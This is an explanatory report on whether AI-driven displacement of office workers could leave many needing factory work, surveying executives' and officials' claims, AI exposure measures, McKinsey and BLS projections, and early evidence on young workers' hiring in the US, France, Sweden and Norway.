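# Could AI job losses leave large numbers of workers needing factory work?

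## Why is factory work proposed as a fallback for workers displaced by AI?

The idea that factories could employ people who lose office jobs to artificial intelligence (AI) grew out of two separate American worries. One is that AI systems now write, calculate, program and answer customers, tasks that employers pay clerks, analysts and junior programmers to do. The other is the long decline of manufacturing, whose share of the US workforce fell from a peak of 38.9% in 1943 to 8% at the end of 2024, according to *Larry Summers praises Ford CEO Jim Farley’s concept of the essential economy* (Ma, 2025). President Donald Trump's administration has raised import tariffs to bring factories back, while some executives complain that they cannot staff existing US plants. Moving displaced office workers into factories can therefore seem to address both worries.

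The idea of factory work as a fallback comes up mostly in interviews and speeches, and one of its most quoted versions was about laid-off federal workers, not people who had lost their jobs to AI. In April 2025, the day after Trump announced tariffs on nearly every trading partner, the commentator Tucker Carlson asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent whether the United States had the workers for a return of manufacturing. Bessent said that with AI, automation and new "smart factories", "we've got all the labor force we need" (transcript, U.S. Treasury, 2025). He added that the government was "shedding excess labor in the federal government", and that afterwards "we will have the labor we need for new manufacturing". The Hill's *Bessent*, a news report on the interview, quotes him slightly differently, with the federal layoffs themselves being what "will give us the labor".

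The civil servants were losing their jobs to budget cuts. Bessent mentioned AI as a reason factories would need fewer workers, which makes his argument awkward as a promise to people out of work. If smart factories need few workers, the country has enough labour to run them, but they cannot hire many people from elsewhere. Bessent gave no figures in that answer and named no programme to move laid-off officials from Washington to plants in other states. When Carlson later listed AI's effect on jobs among the big unknowns, Bessent agreed that the outcome was hard to know. He has stayed optimistic about factories, though, and in June 2026 he told Congress that he did not accept that the manufacturing numbers were soft, Fortune (2026) reported.

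At the Aspen Ideas Festival in June 2025, Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that AI would replace "literally half of all white-collar workers in the U.S." Lichtenberg (2026), in *Ford CEO Jim Farley says America is sleepwalking past its ‘essential economy’*, gives the time span as a decade. Also in June 2025, Farley wrote on LinkedIn that the country was short of 600,000 factory workers and 500,000 construction workers, and Ford repeated the figures in a press release that September. He calls these jobs part of the "essential economy", meaning the work that gets things moved, built or fixed.

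Farley's estimate of the shortage has varied between speeches. At a Ford event in September 2025 he put it at roughly 400,000 technicians and a similar number of factory workers, Fortune (2025) reported. The shortage is also far smaller than the job losses he pairs it with, since half of America's white-collar workers would be tens of millions of people, against about a million vacancies in factories and on building sites combined. Ford has an interest here, because it employs factory workers, needs mechanics and sells vans and trucks to tradespeople. More recently Farley has named particular jobs instead of a fraction. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Ford CEO sees blue-collar workers using AI as a ‘companion’*, reported that in September 2026 he said spreadsheet work in finance, call-centre work and entry-level programming were "definitely going to be changed and eliminated" in the "first inning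 of AI".

Farley also disagrees with Bessent about factories. Mathews (2025), in *Ford CEO says new technologies like AI are leaving many workers behind*, quotes him as saying that robots could so far do perhaps 10% of Ford's operations and humanoid robots might raise that to 20%, "but it's not going to be 80%". So Farley expects plants to keep needing people, whereas Bessent counts on them needing fewer. Farley calls for trade schools, apprenticeships and more respect for manual work, mostly with young people in mind, and does not suggest that laid-off office workers take factory jobs. He said that society must have a plan for the people whom new technology leaves behind and that "we don't have that plan today".

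Alex Karp, who runs the data-analysis company Palantir, similarly said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that AI would destroy humanities jobs, while people with vocational training would have "more than enough" work, according to *Palantir CEO says AI 'will destroy' humanities jobs* (Munis, 2026). Fox Business' *Palantir CEO suggests AI 'bolsters civil liberties'* quotes his example of a battery maker whose American staff do roughly the job that engineers do in Japan. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, emphasizes demand more, arguing that building the data centres and components that AI runs on will itself create factory jobs. *Nvidia's Huang pledges AI will boost manufacturing jobs* (Boak, 2026) describes one test of that belief, a plant in Sherman, Texas, that will make laser material for linking chips. Its owner, Coherent, has a $2 billion partnership with Nvidia.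 Huang's argument leaves open who would fill these jobs.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), who forecast very capable AI, describe an economy in which people turn to manual work because they have little else left to sell, a scenario Farley and Bessent do not describe. In *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note, they expect AI to automate mental work before physical work, because mental tasks leave far more data to learn from and happen entirely on computers. In between, they expect a phase with "lots of humans doing physical labour, as their cognitive labour is no longer useful". Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could watch and advise each of them in real time. Davidson and Hadshar guess that former office workers could roughly double the number of manual workers. They are unsure how this would affect pay, since wages for physical work might rise,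 but less clearly so if many more people are offering it.

Not everyone who foresees a surplus of office workers proposes factory work for them. 虎嗅网's *研究了一辈子日本职场的老头，开始号召年轻人去种地* (2026), a Chinese article about a book by the Japanese industry expert Kazuhiko Toyama, repeats a forecast by the Mitsubishi Research Institute that Japan will have a surplus of 1.8 million clerical workers by 2040. Toyama recommends that they move into "essential" work such as health and elderly care, transport, deliveries, infrastructure maintenance and farming.

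### The replies

Marc Levinson answered Bessent in *Factory Job* soon after the interview. Manufacturers have long said that they cannot find staff. Levinson doubts the usual explanation, that spoiled workers avoid dirty and tiring jobs. He argues that workers are good at finding the best openings, and that many avoid factories because factory jobs are on average no longer good jobs. Manufacturing used to pay more than other industries, but that premium has gone, partly because of foreign competition, and so have many of the benefits that union members enjoyed.

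Tariffs might in theory fix this by raising manufacturers' profits, part of which could reach workers. Levinson's counterexample is primary metals, where steep tariffs protect steel and aluminium, yet production workers earn 5% less after inflation than in 2005. This is only one industry, and the comparison does not show what pay would have been without tariffs, but it casts doubt on the assumption that protected factories will pay well. Levinson also criticises Bessent for treating workers as a stock to be moved around, when they have to be persuaded to take the jobs, though he does not dispute that the country has enough people.

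In *We Can't Weld Our Way Out of an AI Employment Crisis*, an August 2026 essay for Kiplinger, Jennifer Schwab Wangers argues against the broader advice to "learn a trade". In many parts of the United States, a new heating and air conditioning technician earns $20 to $25 an hour, or about $42,000 to $52,000 for a full-time year. Someone who has spent 15 years building a six-figure career, with a mortgage to match, would face a drastic pay cut. Wangers also points to the loss of status and identity, and notes that large retraining programmes have struggled for decades to bring displaced workers back to their old earnings. Some companies pay for training in the trades, but they designed those schemes to fill shortages, not to retrain large numbers of former office workers.

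Wangers runs marketing and sales at a company that sells workforce training, and the essay's remedy includes job placement, counselling and soft-skills training as well as income support. The author is therefore not a neutral judge of what displaced workers need. But the pay comparison doesn't depend on the author's neutrality, and it applies to factory work as much as to the trades. A job can be open, secure and respectable and still be a poor replacement for the one a worker lost.

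Others object to singling out factories. Ma reported that Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, praised Farley's "essential economy" because it includes moving and fixing things as well as making them, and so avoids the fashion to "fetishize manufacturing". Lincicome (2026) argues in *There's Nothing Special About Factory Jobs* that a rise in "manufacturing jobs" is a poor goal for national policy and a poor measure of its success.

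### Exposure, displacement and kinds of factory job

Much of the disagreement comes from people using one word for different things, most often by confusing AI exposure with displacement. Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. Displacement means that someone loses a job because the employer no longer needs a person to do that work. Wangers, for example, writes that AI can already perform the equivalent of more than one in ten US jobs, but that figure adds up tasks spread across a great many jobs. If AI takes over a tenth of what each of ten bookkeepers does, exposure is the same whether their employer dismisses one of them, waits for one to retire, or keeps all ten and has them check more accounts.

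Young people who never get hired make this harder to count. Farley likes to mention that hiring of entry-level workers at technology companies has halved since 2019. Those would-be programmers have not lost a job, so they are not displaced in the strict sense, but they may end up looking for the same alternatives as people who have. (The starting date is also well before today's AI systems, so AI cannot account for the whole drop.)

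Forecasts of displacement vary enormously. *AI Is Waging War on White-Collar Jobs. It Won't End Well*, an Advisor Perspectives column sympathetic to Farley's view, cites a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. The paper projects that demand for clerical workers will fall by 0.85% a year relative to mid-wage occupations over the next decade, with smaller falls for managers and professionals. That is a relative fall of about 8% for clerical work over ten years, whereas Farley spoke of AI displacing half of all white-collar workers.

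The term "factory jobs" is also ambiguous. Manufacturing employment covers everyone who works for a manufacturer, including accountants, engineers and sales staff. Production work covers only hands-on jobs, such as assembler, machine operator, welder and machinist. A finance analyst at Ford counts towards manufacturing employment but does the spreadsheet work that Farley expects AI to eliminate. Manufacturing employment could therefore fall while production work grew, or the other way round, and readers of a headline about "manufacturing jobs" could not tell which had happened.

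The difference between assembly-line work and skilled technician work matters a great deal to a newcomer. A line worker repeats a set of operations, while a skilled tradesperson finds out why a robot has stopped and repairs it. Lichtenberg reports that Ford has more than 10,000 skilled-trades workers, roughly a fifth of the 56,000 employees whom the United Auto Workers union represents. Farley's complaints about shortages often concern skilled people. He has said that well-paid jobs across the country stand empty because they require specialised skills, and in November 2025 he said that Ford could not fill 5,000 mechanic positions paying up to $120,000, according to Fortune (2025). Those 5,000 vacancies are not production jobs, because mechanics repair vehicles. Brian Singer of the bank Goldman Sachs, whom Lichtenberg quotes on the building of power grids, says that electricians need four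 years of training. A shortage of electricians is therefore weak evidence that factories could soon hire a former call-centre agent.

A fallback job is one that people take because the work they had or trained for is no longer available. The same job can be a fallback for one person and a first choice for another. Farley would like young people to prefer the trades, and if they did, more of them would work in factories by choice. He has trouble making that case even at Ford, where he says veteran workers have told him that working in the plants "is no longer a career".

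### What would have to be true

For AI to leave large numbers of people needing factory work, and for factories to provide it, several things must hold at once:

1. AI displaces many workers. Employers have to remove posts, or stop filling them, on a scale well beyond the ordinary turnover of the labour market.
2. Other jobs do not absorb those workers. Care, transport, construction, shops and new kinds of office work all compete for the same people, and Toyama expects much of the demand in Japan to come from there.
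3. Factories need people, and specifically people without years of training behind them.
4. The displaced workers can do the work, physically and technically, after whatever retraining is on offer.
5. They will accept the pay and the place. A job in Texas is of limited use to someone with a house and a working spouse in New Jersey.
6. The jobs last long enough to be worth the move.

If displaced workers had nowhere else to go, they would need factory work. That need would not create factory jobs, so it could go unmet. The conditions also depend on one another. For instance, weak demand for office workers would make people more willing to accept lower pay, and a large number of applicants might then push pay down further.

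AI progress makes factory work an especially uncertain fallback. The faster AI improves, the more office workers it may displace, and the sooner it may learn to run the machines they were expected to operate. Davidson and Hadshar treat their phase of mass manual labour as temporary because, once human workers are working as efficiently as they can, further demand pushes companies to develop robots that replace them.

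## Which occupations is AI expected to hit, and how many workers might have to move?

Most forecasts of who will lose work to AI start from estimates of each occupation's exposure to AI. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) introduced the most influential measure of exposure. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and has an interest in its models seeming important, but much later research by others uses the same scores.

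### How an exposure score is built

Eloundou and colleagues used a US government database that breaks 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. Human annotators and, separately, OpenAI's GPT-4 judged whether a large language model (the type of AI behind ChatGPT) would at least halve the time a person needs for a piece of work, with no loss of quality. Some work passes that test with the model alone, such as drafting a routine letter. Other work passes only with additional software built around the model, such as a link to a company's customer records, and the rest does not pass.

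An occupation's score, from 0 to 1, is the share of its tasks for which the model alone is enough, plus half the share that also need the added software (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025, *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*). The half weight is a rough allowance for the cost and trouble of building the software.

Suppose a payroll clerk has 20 tasks (the counts here are invented). A language model alone would halve the time for five of them, such as answering staff emails about payslips. Eight more would speed up that much only with software connected to the payroll system. The other seven, such as sorting out a dispute face to face, would not speed up that much. The clerk's score is 5/20 + 0.5 × 8/20 = 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45. A machine operator with one task of the first kind, two of the second and 17 that AI would barely speed up would score 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10.

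The clerk would score 0.25 if software-dependent tasks counted for nothing and 0.65 if they counted in full. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), which tests how sensitive scores are to this choice, cites a systematic review that found that different methods often reach contradictory conclusions. National estimates also depend on how software is counted. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that language models alone could greatly speed up about 15% of all tasks that US workers do, and that added software would raise this to between 47% and 56%. By the human ratings, 3% of workers had more than half their tasks exposed to a model alone, compared with as many as 49% once the annotators allowed for extra software and other kinds of generative AI. The most quoted estimates are that about 80% of workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19% at least half.

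The score doesn't distinguish a tool that helps the clerk from one that replaces the clerk, as Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge. Counting tasks also ignores how long each one takes, and our clerk might spend half the week on one of the seven tasks that AI cannot speed up. Massenkoff and McCrory, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, try to correct for this by having the company's model Claude estimate the time each task takes. The score also doesn't measure whether anyone is using AI, as *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) points out for the half-weighted version.

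The scores are also dated, because the annotators worked in 2023 and had models of the GPT-3.5 generation in mind. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) argues that policy research on who will suffer, how and when still relies on those scores, while improved methods circulate mainly among specialists. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) argues that such scores lose validity quickly and need regular rechecking. Data on how people actually use AI only partly solves the problem, because it covers one AI company's customers and understates what AI could do where employers are slow to adopt it. The 2023 scores are therefore more useful for ranking occupations than for judging how much of any job AI could do today, which is probably a good deal more than they indicate.

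### Which jobs score high and which low

In August 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) tried to combine the competing measures. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* draw on three theoretical scores, including the one by Eloundou and colleagues, and two based on records of people using Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. BLS ranked 831 occupations on each measure and then sorted them into four levels. According to TechInformed, 206 occupations, about a quarter, are in the highest level, "very high", including web developers and customer service representatives. The levels are relative, so "very high" means only that an occupation is more exposed than most others. BLS adds that the theoretical scores assume AI is no more capable than it was in mid-2023. All five measures also treat each occupation as a set of separate tasks, so they ignore the possibility that one hard-to-automate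 task could keep a person doing the whole job.

Across measures, jobs that involve handling information on a computer rank near the top for AI exposure, and hands-on work in factories and on building sites ranks near the bottom. Eloundou and colleagues found that programming and writing skills are associated with high exposure, and that exposure tends to rise with pay and with the preparation a job requires. Industries that process information score high, while manufacturing, agriculture and mining score low. When BLS staff adjust their employment projections for AI, most of the changes are in computing, business and finance, sales, office support, the arts and media, and law, according to BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*.

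In these rankings, the typical factory worker is less exposed than the typical accountant, the opposite of the pattern with most earlier technology. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Turning Back the Clock on the Job Market?* (2026) describes a study by Huben Liu, Dimitris Papanikolaou, Lawrence Schmidt and Bryan Seegmiller, who compared patents from 1850 to 2024 with a language model's descriptions of the tasks in jobs listed in the US census. They counted a task as exposed to an invention when the text of the patent closely matched the task's description.

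Manual tasks were by far the most exposed to new technology from the mid-19th century onward. Computers began to raise the exposure of mental tasks around the middle of the 20th century, but manual tasks remained more exposed. Over the 20th century as a whole, technology favoured better-paid and better-educated workers, and the clerical jobs that employed many women, over transport and manufacturing jobs that mostly employed men. In the study's simulation of AI over the next five to ten years, the pattern reverses. Demand falls for clerical, technical and managerial jobs relative to manual ones, and for jobs with many women relative to jobs with many men. Jobs that require a lot of education lose ground to those that require less, but jobs with average education requirements lose the most.

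The increase is only relative, because the study does not predict more blue-collar jobs. If an economy with 60 office jobs and 40 manual ones loses 20 of the office jobs, the manual share rises from 40% to 50% even though nobody has hired another manual worker. The simulation is therefore much stronger evidence that AI will push people out of offices than that factories will take them in.

An occupation with a high score need not shrink. From 1910 onward, exposure to new technology generally slowed an occupation's employment growth. But when the technology affected only a small part of the job, employment grew faster, because workers could put their effort into the remaining tasks. Seegmiller and colleagues found a similar pattern for AI between 2014 and 2023. So of two occupations with similar scores, one could grow while the other shrinks, depending on whether the remaining tasks are worth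 paying someone to do.

### Looking below the level of the task

Gao and Huang (2026), in *The atomic structure of work*, wanted a unit smaller than the task that would show the physical and mental steps within a job. Their example is a plumber mending a burst pipe. A language model can write the message that schedules the appointment, deal with the customer and issue the invoice, but no system now on the market can crawl under the sink. A single score for "plumber" averages these steps together.

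Gao and Huang had several language models break 1,961 work activities into 15,817 small steps and vote on the results. They then grouped the steps by the similarity of their wording, and added AI exposure scores only after that. On their own index, which runs from 0 to 1, physical work with tools averaged 0.054 and planning and design averaged 0.499, with the other groups close together in between. The gap was far larger than any they got by randomly shuffling the same activities 20,000 times, and it also appeared when they used GPT-4's ratings from Eloundou and colleagues.

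Gao and Huang found that hands-on work was the most exposed and planning the least in Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's 2013 ratings of how easily computers could take over occupations, the reverse of the order in newer scores. Across 618 occupations, jobs with more language work tended to be rated less automatable in 2013 (a correlation of −0.40). Gao and Huang conclude that a ranking reflects the technology of its time. Today's scores may therefore not reliably identify safe occupations, since better robots could change the ranking again. Some of the reversal also reflects differences in what each generation of researchers counted as automation.

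The labels on groups of steps can mislead too. Gao and Huang's "diagnostic analysis" category appears moderately exposed as a whole, but when they split it more finely, monitoring physical equipment scored 0.031 and analysing data 0.604. A technician who listens to a pump and an analyst who studies its sensor readings both diagnose faults, but the analyst's work is far more exposed to AI. Care work is harder to place. Seegmiller says interpersonal skills have always looked the least exposed, whereas Gao and Huang put face-to-face service in the middle of their range, well above tool work.

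### McKinsey's estimate of how many must move

To turn scores into numbers of workers, a forecaster has to assume how fast employers adopt AI, whether cheaper work leads customers to buy more of it, and which new jobs appear. The most detailed recent attempt is *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), published in September by the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of a consultancy that advises companies on such changes. It estimates that roughly 11 million US workers in declining occupations, about 7% of employees, may have to move to a different occupation by 2035. The range is 6 to 16 million, depending on the pace of adoption and how far automation reduces the demand for labour.

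The figure is much smaller than McKinsey's estimate of what machines could do. Estrada (2026) reported for *Fortune* that, according to McKinsey, more than half of US work hours could be automatable over the next decade, including about 80% of those in office and administrative support. But automated hours do not translate directly into lost jobs, since staff can spend the time on something else. In McKinsey's model, automation reduces labour demand by the equivalent of about 36 million jobs, while about 41 million jobs come from economic growth, an ageing population's need for care, the building of AI infrastructure, and new kinds of work that AI might create. Much of the shift happens inside occupations. McKinsey's historical example is the electronic spreadsheet, which eliminated clerical jobs built on manual calculation but did not eliminate accountants.

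The 11 million are workers whose own occupations would not grow enough to make up for the jobs lost. Some would find work in a neighbouring occupation, but about 770,000 a year, 3.6 times the historical rate, would have to move to a different broad group, such as from shops to health care. That comes to 7.7 million people over ten years. *AI will create more jobs than it kills, McKinsey says* (Gioino, 2026) notes that about 788,000 workers a year made such moves between 2019 and 2022, without lasting damage by McKinsey's account. But *McKinsey research shows AI creating more jobs than automation displaces* (Catlin, 2026), an article by the institute's director and a fellow McKinsey partner, points out that the pandemic surge lasted a year or two, while this one would last at least a decade.

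McKinsey expects the biggest job losses in office and administrative support, retail and sales, and transport and logistics, and much of the growth in health care, construction and management. Factory production is not among the main growth areas, though Catlin names one kind of production work, fabrication, as likely to grow. Catlin gives the example of a packager moving into fabrication, who would already have about 52% of the skills, need no credential and get a meaningful pay rise, but would still have to learn mechanical assembly, drilling and the use of particular machines.

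That is a move from one manual job to another. For workers in declining office jobs, McKinsey suggests moving to better office jobs. Catlin's example is an administrative assistant who becomes a project manager. The assistant's present duties cover about 58% of a project manager's work, and project managers earn more. But many employers ask for a bachelor's degree and a professional certificate, which might take the assistant several years and thousands of dollars to get.

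Low-paid workers are also the most at risk in McKinsey's model. More than 70% of the declining employment is in the bottom two fifths of the pay scale, and low earners are 7.6 times as likely as high earners to have to change occupation. Exposure scores, by contrast, tend to rise with pay. The difference is partly because McKinsey counts all kinds of automation, including those that affect shops and warehouses. It also expects AI to help people in management and law, where judgement and accountability matter, more often than it replaces them. If McKinsey is right, the typical person looking for new work is closer to a shop assistant or a filing clerk than to a lawyer, and would lose less by taking a factory wage than the six-figure professionals who feature in much of the debate.

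Few of them would find the move easy. Only about one in seven has what McKinsey calls a direct pathway, meaning a growing job that needs little retraining and pays no less. Almost half face an "unpaved" one, with large skill gaps, lower pay or extra credentials in the way. About 85% of growing jobs require a credential of some kind. The law demands it for 38%, and employers merely prefer it for the other 47%, so companies could remove more than half of that obstacle themselves. Gioino reports that 76% of growing jobs cannot be done from home, which rules them out for some people who live elsewhere. Even a short course can cost too much if it means months without wages. (Economists have a separate index of adaptive capacity for how well different workers could cope with losing their jobs.)

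McKinsey describes its numbers, including the 11 million changes of occupation it expects, as outputs of a model under a base set of assumptions. The net gain in jobs it projects is the small difference between two very large estimates, and it would disappear if growth created an eighth fewer jobs than the 41 million McKinsey expects. In 2023 the firm forecast 12 million changes of occupation by 2030. It now expects slightly fewer by 2035, although AI has become far more capable since then, which suggests that the total depends more on assumptions about employers and demand than on what AI can do.

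### The official projection

BLS expects much less disruption. Its *Employment Projections* (2026) shows total US employment growing 3.5%, from 170.3 million in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035. Office and administrative support is projected to lose 752,100 jobs, or 4.0%, the largest loss of any occupational group, and BLS gives automation, some of it powered by AI, as a reason. Sales jobs are projected to fall by 1.4%.

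High exposure to AI does not always mean decline in these projections. BLS expects computer and mathematical occupations to grow by 7.3%, twice the average, because companies will need people to build and run AI systems. BLS clearly disagrees with McKinsey about transport. The charts in its *Employment Projections — 2025−2035* (2026) show jobs in transportation and material moving growing by 4.3%.

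BLS expects manufacturing as an industry to gain 72,100 jobs, or 0.6%, while production occupations decline by 0.4% because manufacturers keep installing automated machinery. Both numbers are net changes, so they leave out the jobs that open when people retire or quit. Still, the expected gain across all of manufacturing, including engineers and office staff, is less than a tenth of the expected loss in office support.

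BLS projects only modest effects from AI because its method assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace. BLS says the results are unlikely to be reasonable if progress is much faster. The agency has no data on which industries AI would make more productive first, and it adjusts its projections only where the evidence is convincing. The method also assumes full employment in 2035, so it cannot project a large group of displaced workers without jobs, however likely that outcome is. The projections are therefore a reasonable guide if AI affects jobs as earlier technologies did, but a poor guide to the scenario that Farley and others have in mind.

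### A much faster forecast

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, argue that standard exposure scores miss the most important recent change in AI. The scores assume that software takes over one task at a time and leaves a person to coordinate the rest. An AI agent instead receives a goal, chooses its tools, works through the steps and delivers a finished product. Suppose such a system could close a company's monthly accounts at 80% of a bookkeeper's quality, and one human reviewer could catch the mistakes of fifty systems. The company would have little reason to keep its bookkeepers for the other 20% of the work, so it would eliminate the job and keep a few people to handle exceptions.

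If that is right, the historical finding that partial exposure helps employment is less reassuring. That finding depends on workers having valuable tasks left to concentrate on, and an agent that also does the coordinating leaves fewer of them. It is unclear, though, how many employers would accept work at 80% quality.

Gupta and Kumar score each occupation's risk from AI agents. For each task, they multiply four numbers: its importance to the job, how well AI can do it, how far an agent can finish it without handing it back to a person, and how widely employers in the region will have adopted agents by a given year. They cut the third number by 40% for tasks that require physical presence and by 30% for tasks that carry legal responsibility, then add up the results for each occupation. The study covers 236 occupations in finance, law, health care, health-care support, sales and clerical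 work in five American technology centres. They project that 93.2% of these occupations will pass the moderate-risk threshold of 0.35 in the San Francisco Bay Area by 2030.

The percentage sounds more dramatic than the scores behind it, since credit analysts, judges and sustainability specialists score between 0.43 and 0.47, far below the 0.65 that marks high risk. The scores also depend heavily on the adoption curve, which with Gupta and Kumar's own settings reaches about 91% in the Bay Area in 2030 and about 69% in New York. An occupation that scores 0.45 in San Francisco would therefore score only about 0.34 in New York and drop below the moderate line, even though the work and the AI are the same. It is also odd that judges rank near the top, because a court needs a person with legal authority even if a machine could draft every ruling.

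The method may also underestimate AI, because Gupta and Kumar took many of their ratings of AI's abilities from tests of GPT-4-generation models, which current systems far outperform. The paper does not estimate how many people would be out of work, so it cannot confirm Farley's forecast that AI will replace half of white-collar workers. It does list seventeen kinds of new job, mostly in supervising and working alongside AI. It does not cover production work. Its ratings of 0.10 for manual dexterity and zero for physical strength are for software agents, and robots would need separate ratings.

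## How much displacement has AI caused so far?

In the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the United States has not seen a general loss of jobs to AI, but employers have hired fewer people in their early twenties for the occupations most exposed to it. The most detailed evidence comes from the payroll company ADP, whose clients employ more than 26 million US workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses a sample of ADP's records to track employment by age and occupation almost in real time.

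The study covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using GPT-4's ratings from Eloundou and colleagues. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while in the other three it grew by about 10%. Employment of young workers in the two most exposed groups is therefore about 19% lower than it would be if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three.

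About half of that 19% gap is growth that the exposed occupations missed, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of young office workers lost their jobs. But the gap has widened from 15% in July 2025.

Older workers have not seen a similar fall in employment. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups of occupations grew by about 10%. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a sharp fall in their employment has little effect on the total.

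The difference came from hiring, not from firms getting rid of more young people. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell after 2022, at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least. The payroll records therefore show very little displacement in the strict sense.

### What else could explain the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured what AI caused, but some details point towards AI. Using records of what people do with Claude, they found that young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to the model, but not in the same way where people mostly use it for help. The fall was steepest in the states where people use Claude most.

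Education is the most serious rival explanation. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, who may have had a bad few years for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. When the researchers adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths shrank from about 18 percentage points to 9. In a second sample it shrank from 19 to 6, small enough to be chance. But it's unclear whether this adjustment is right, because AI may well be best at the kind of knowledge universities teach. In that case, adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect.

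Education doesn't fully explain the gap either, because the gap also appears in occupations that employ few graduates, where it affects workers up to the age of 30. This suggests that experience protects people without degrees less well. Among office workers, they would probably take the smallest pay cut by moving to factory work.

The pandemic makes it harder to tell when AI began to affect jobs. Jobs that people could do from home boomed in 2020 and were already declining before ChatGPT came out. Relative to the occupations least exposed to AI, young people's employment in the most exposed ones rose by about 13 points up to the middle of 2020 and has fallen by about 30 since. About 13 of those 30 points reversed the boom. The other 17 left relative employment well below its 2018 and 2019 level, and most of that further fall came after 2022. SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute,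 notes that other researchers have found weaker hiring of exposed young workers in the US and Britain "beginning in 2022". ChatGPT came out in the last weeks of that year, so part of the slowdown may have started without it.

Rising interest rates and the slump in technology hiring explain less of the gap, which hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, or when they left out computer occupations. The role of remote work is still disputed. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler, using online professional profiles and job adverts, found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link with AI, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not find this in the payroll data.

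The hardest question is whether ADP's clients represent the country. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in ADP's payroll sample but only about 2 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The gaps in the two sources are similar in professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points, and differ mainly in education, health care and public administration. Some young people may also have found similar work at firms outside ADP's sample, which contains few very small businesses. Young people's employment in white-collar industries has probably weakened, but 19% probably overstates the gap for the economy as a whole.

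Another way to isolate AI's effect is to compare employers instead of occupations. Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini Maasoum used résumés and job adverts covering 62 million workers at 285,000 firms, and counted a firm as an AI adopter if it had advertised for people to integrate AI into its work. According to AI World, junior hiring at the adopters slowed sharply from early 2023 while their senior employment kept growing. Firms that adopt AI may differ from other firms in other ways, but the result matches the payroll data even though the method is different.

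### France, Sweden and Norway

French records show the same pattern of fewer hires without many more departures. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for France's central bank by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, combined official records of people starting and leaving jobs with a survey of firms' AI use. Among people aged 21 to 29, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, hires on permanent contracts in the most exposed occupations fell 28% between November 2022 and March 2026, against 7.5% in the least exposed. That amounts to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year in the exposed occupations.

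The fall in hiring does not amount to 75,000 fewer jobs a year, because departures from permanent contracts also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least. Suppose one of the most exposed occupations used to have 100 hires and 100 departures a year. If hires fell by 28% and departures by 23%, the occupation would have 72 hires and 77 departures, so it would shrink by 5 people, not 28. Consistent with this, Bergeaud and colleagues also found no significant difference in total employment between firms reporting intensive AI use and other firms. For people leaving university, however, the 28% fall in hiring matters more than the net change in jobs.

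Researchers at Örebro University and the research institute Ratio found that young people in Sweden are struggling to get jobs in AI-related fields, while employment of older workers in those fields is rising (Örebro University, *Generative AI is making it harder for young people*, 2026). They link the overall drop in job adverts mainly to a weaker economy. On this account, AI mostly affects who gets the jobs rather than how many there are.

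Norway is the best counterexample so far to the American pattern. In 2025, 35% of Norwegian workers used generative AI at work, the highest share in Europe, against an EU average of 15%. If heavy use were enough to hurt young workers, the harm should appear there early. Norwegian SciTech News (2026) reported that researchers in Norway used three methods to compare young people in more and less exposed occupations before and after AI became widely available. They found no evidence that AI had made young workers particularly vulnerable. The American pattern may therefore depend on something besides the technology, such as how easily firms can change their hiring plans or how strong the economy is.

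### What AI could do and what people use it for

The effects have been modest partly because people use AI for far less than it could do. In a 2026 study for Anthropic, Massenkoff and McCrory measured what they call observed exposure. It counts the tasks that Eloundou and colleagues rated as exposed, but only if they appear often enough in work-related use of Claude. Fully automated tasks get full weight, and tasks where the model only assists get half.

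Language models could in theory speed up 94% of the work in computer and mathematical occupations, but observed exposure was only 33%. The theoretical figure for office and administrative work is 90%. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%, and data entry clerks reached 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and motorcycle mechanics, had no observed exposure. The observed figures cover only Claude, and use has probably grown since as models have improved.

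Massenkoff and McCrory then used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate, to compare unemployment among the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure and among workers with none. Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment in the exposed group has risen very slightly relative to the unexposed group, by an amount indistinguishable from zero. The method could detect a difference of about one percentage point, so it should have detected a white-collar slump on the scale of the 2007–2009 recession, which would double the exposed group's unemployment from 3% to 6%.

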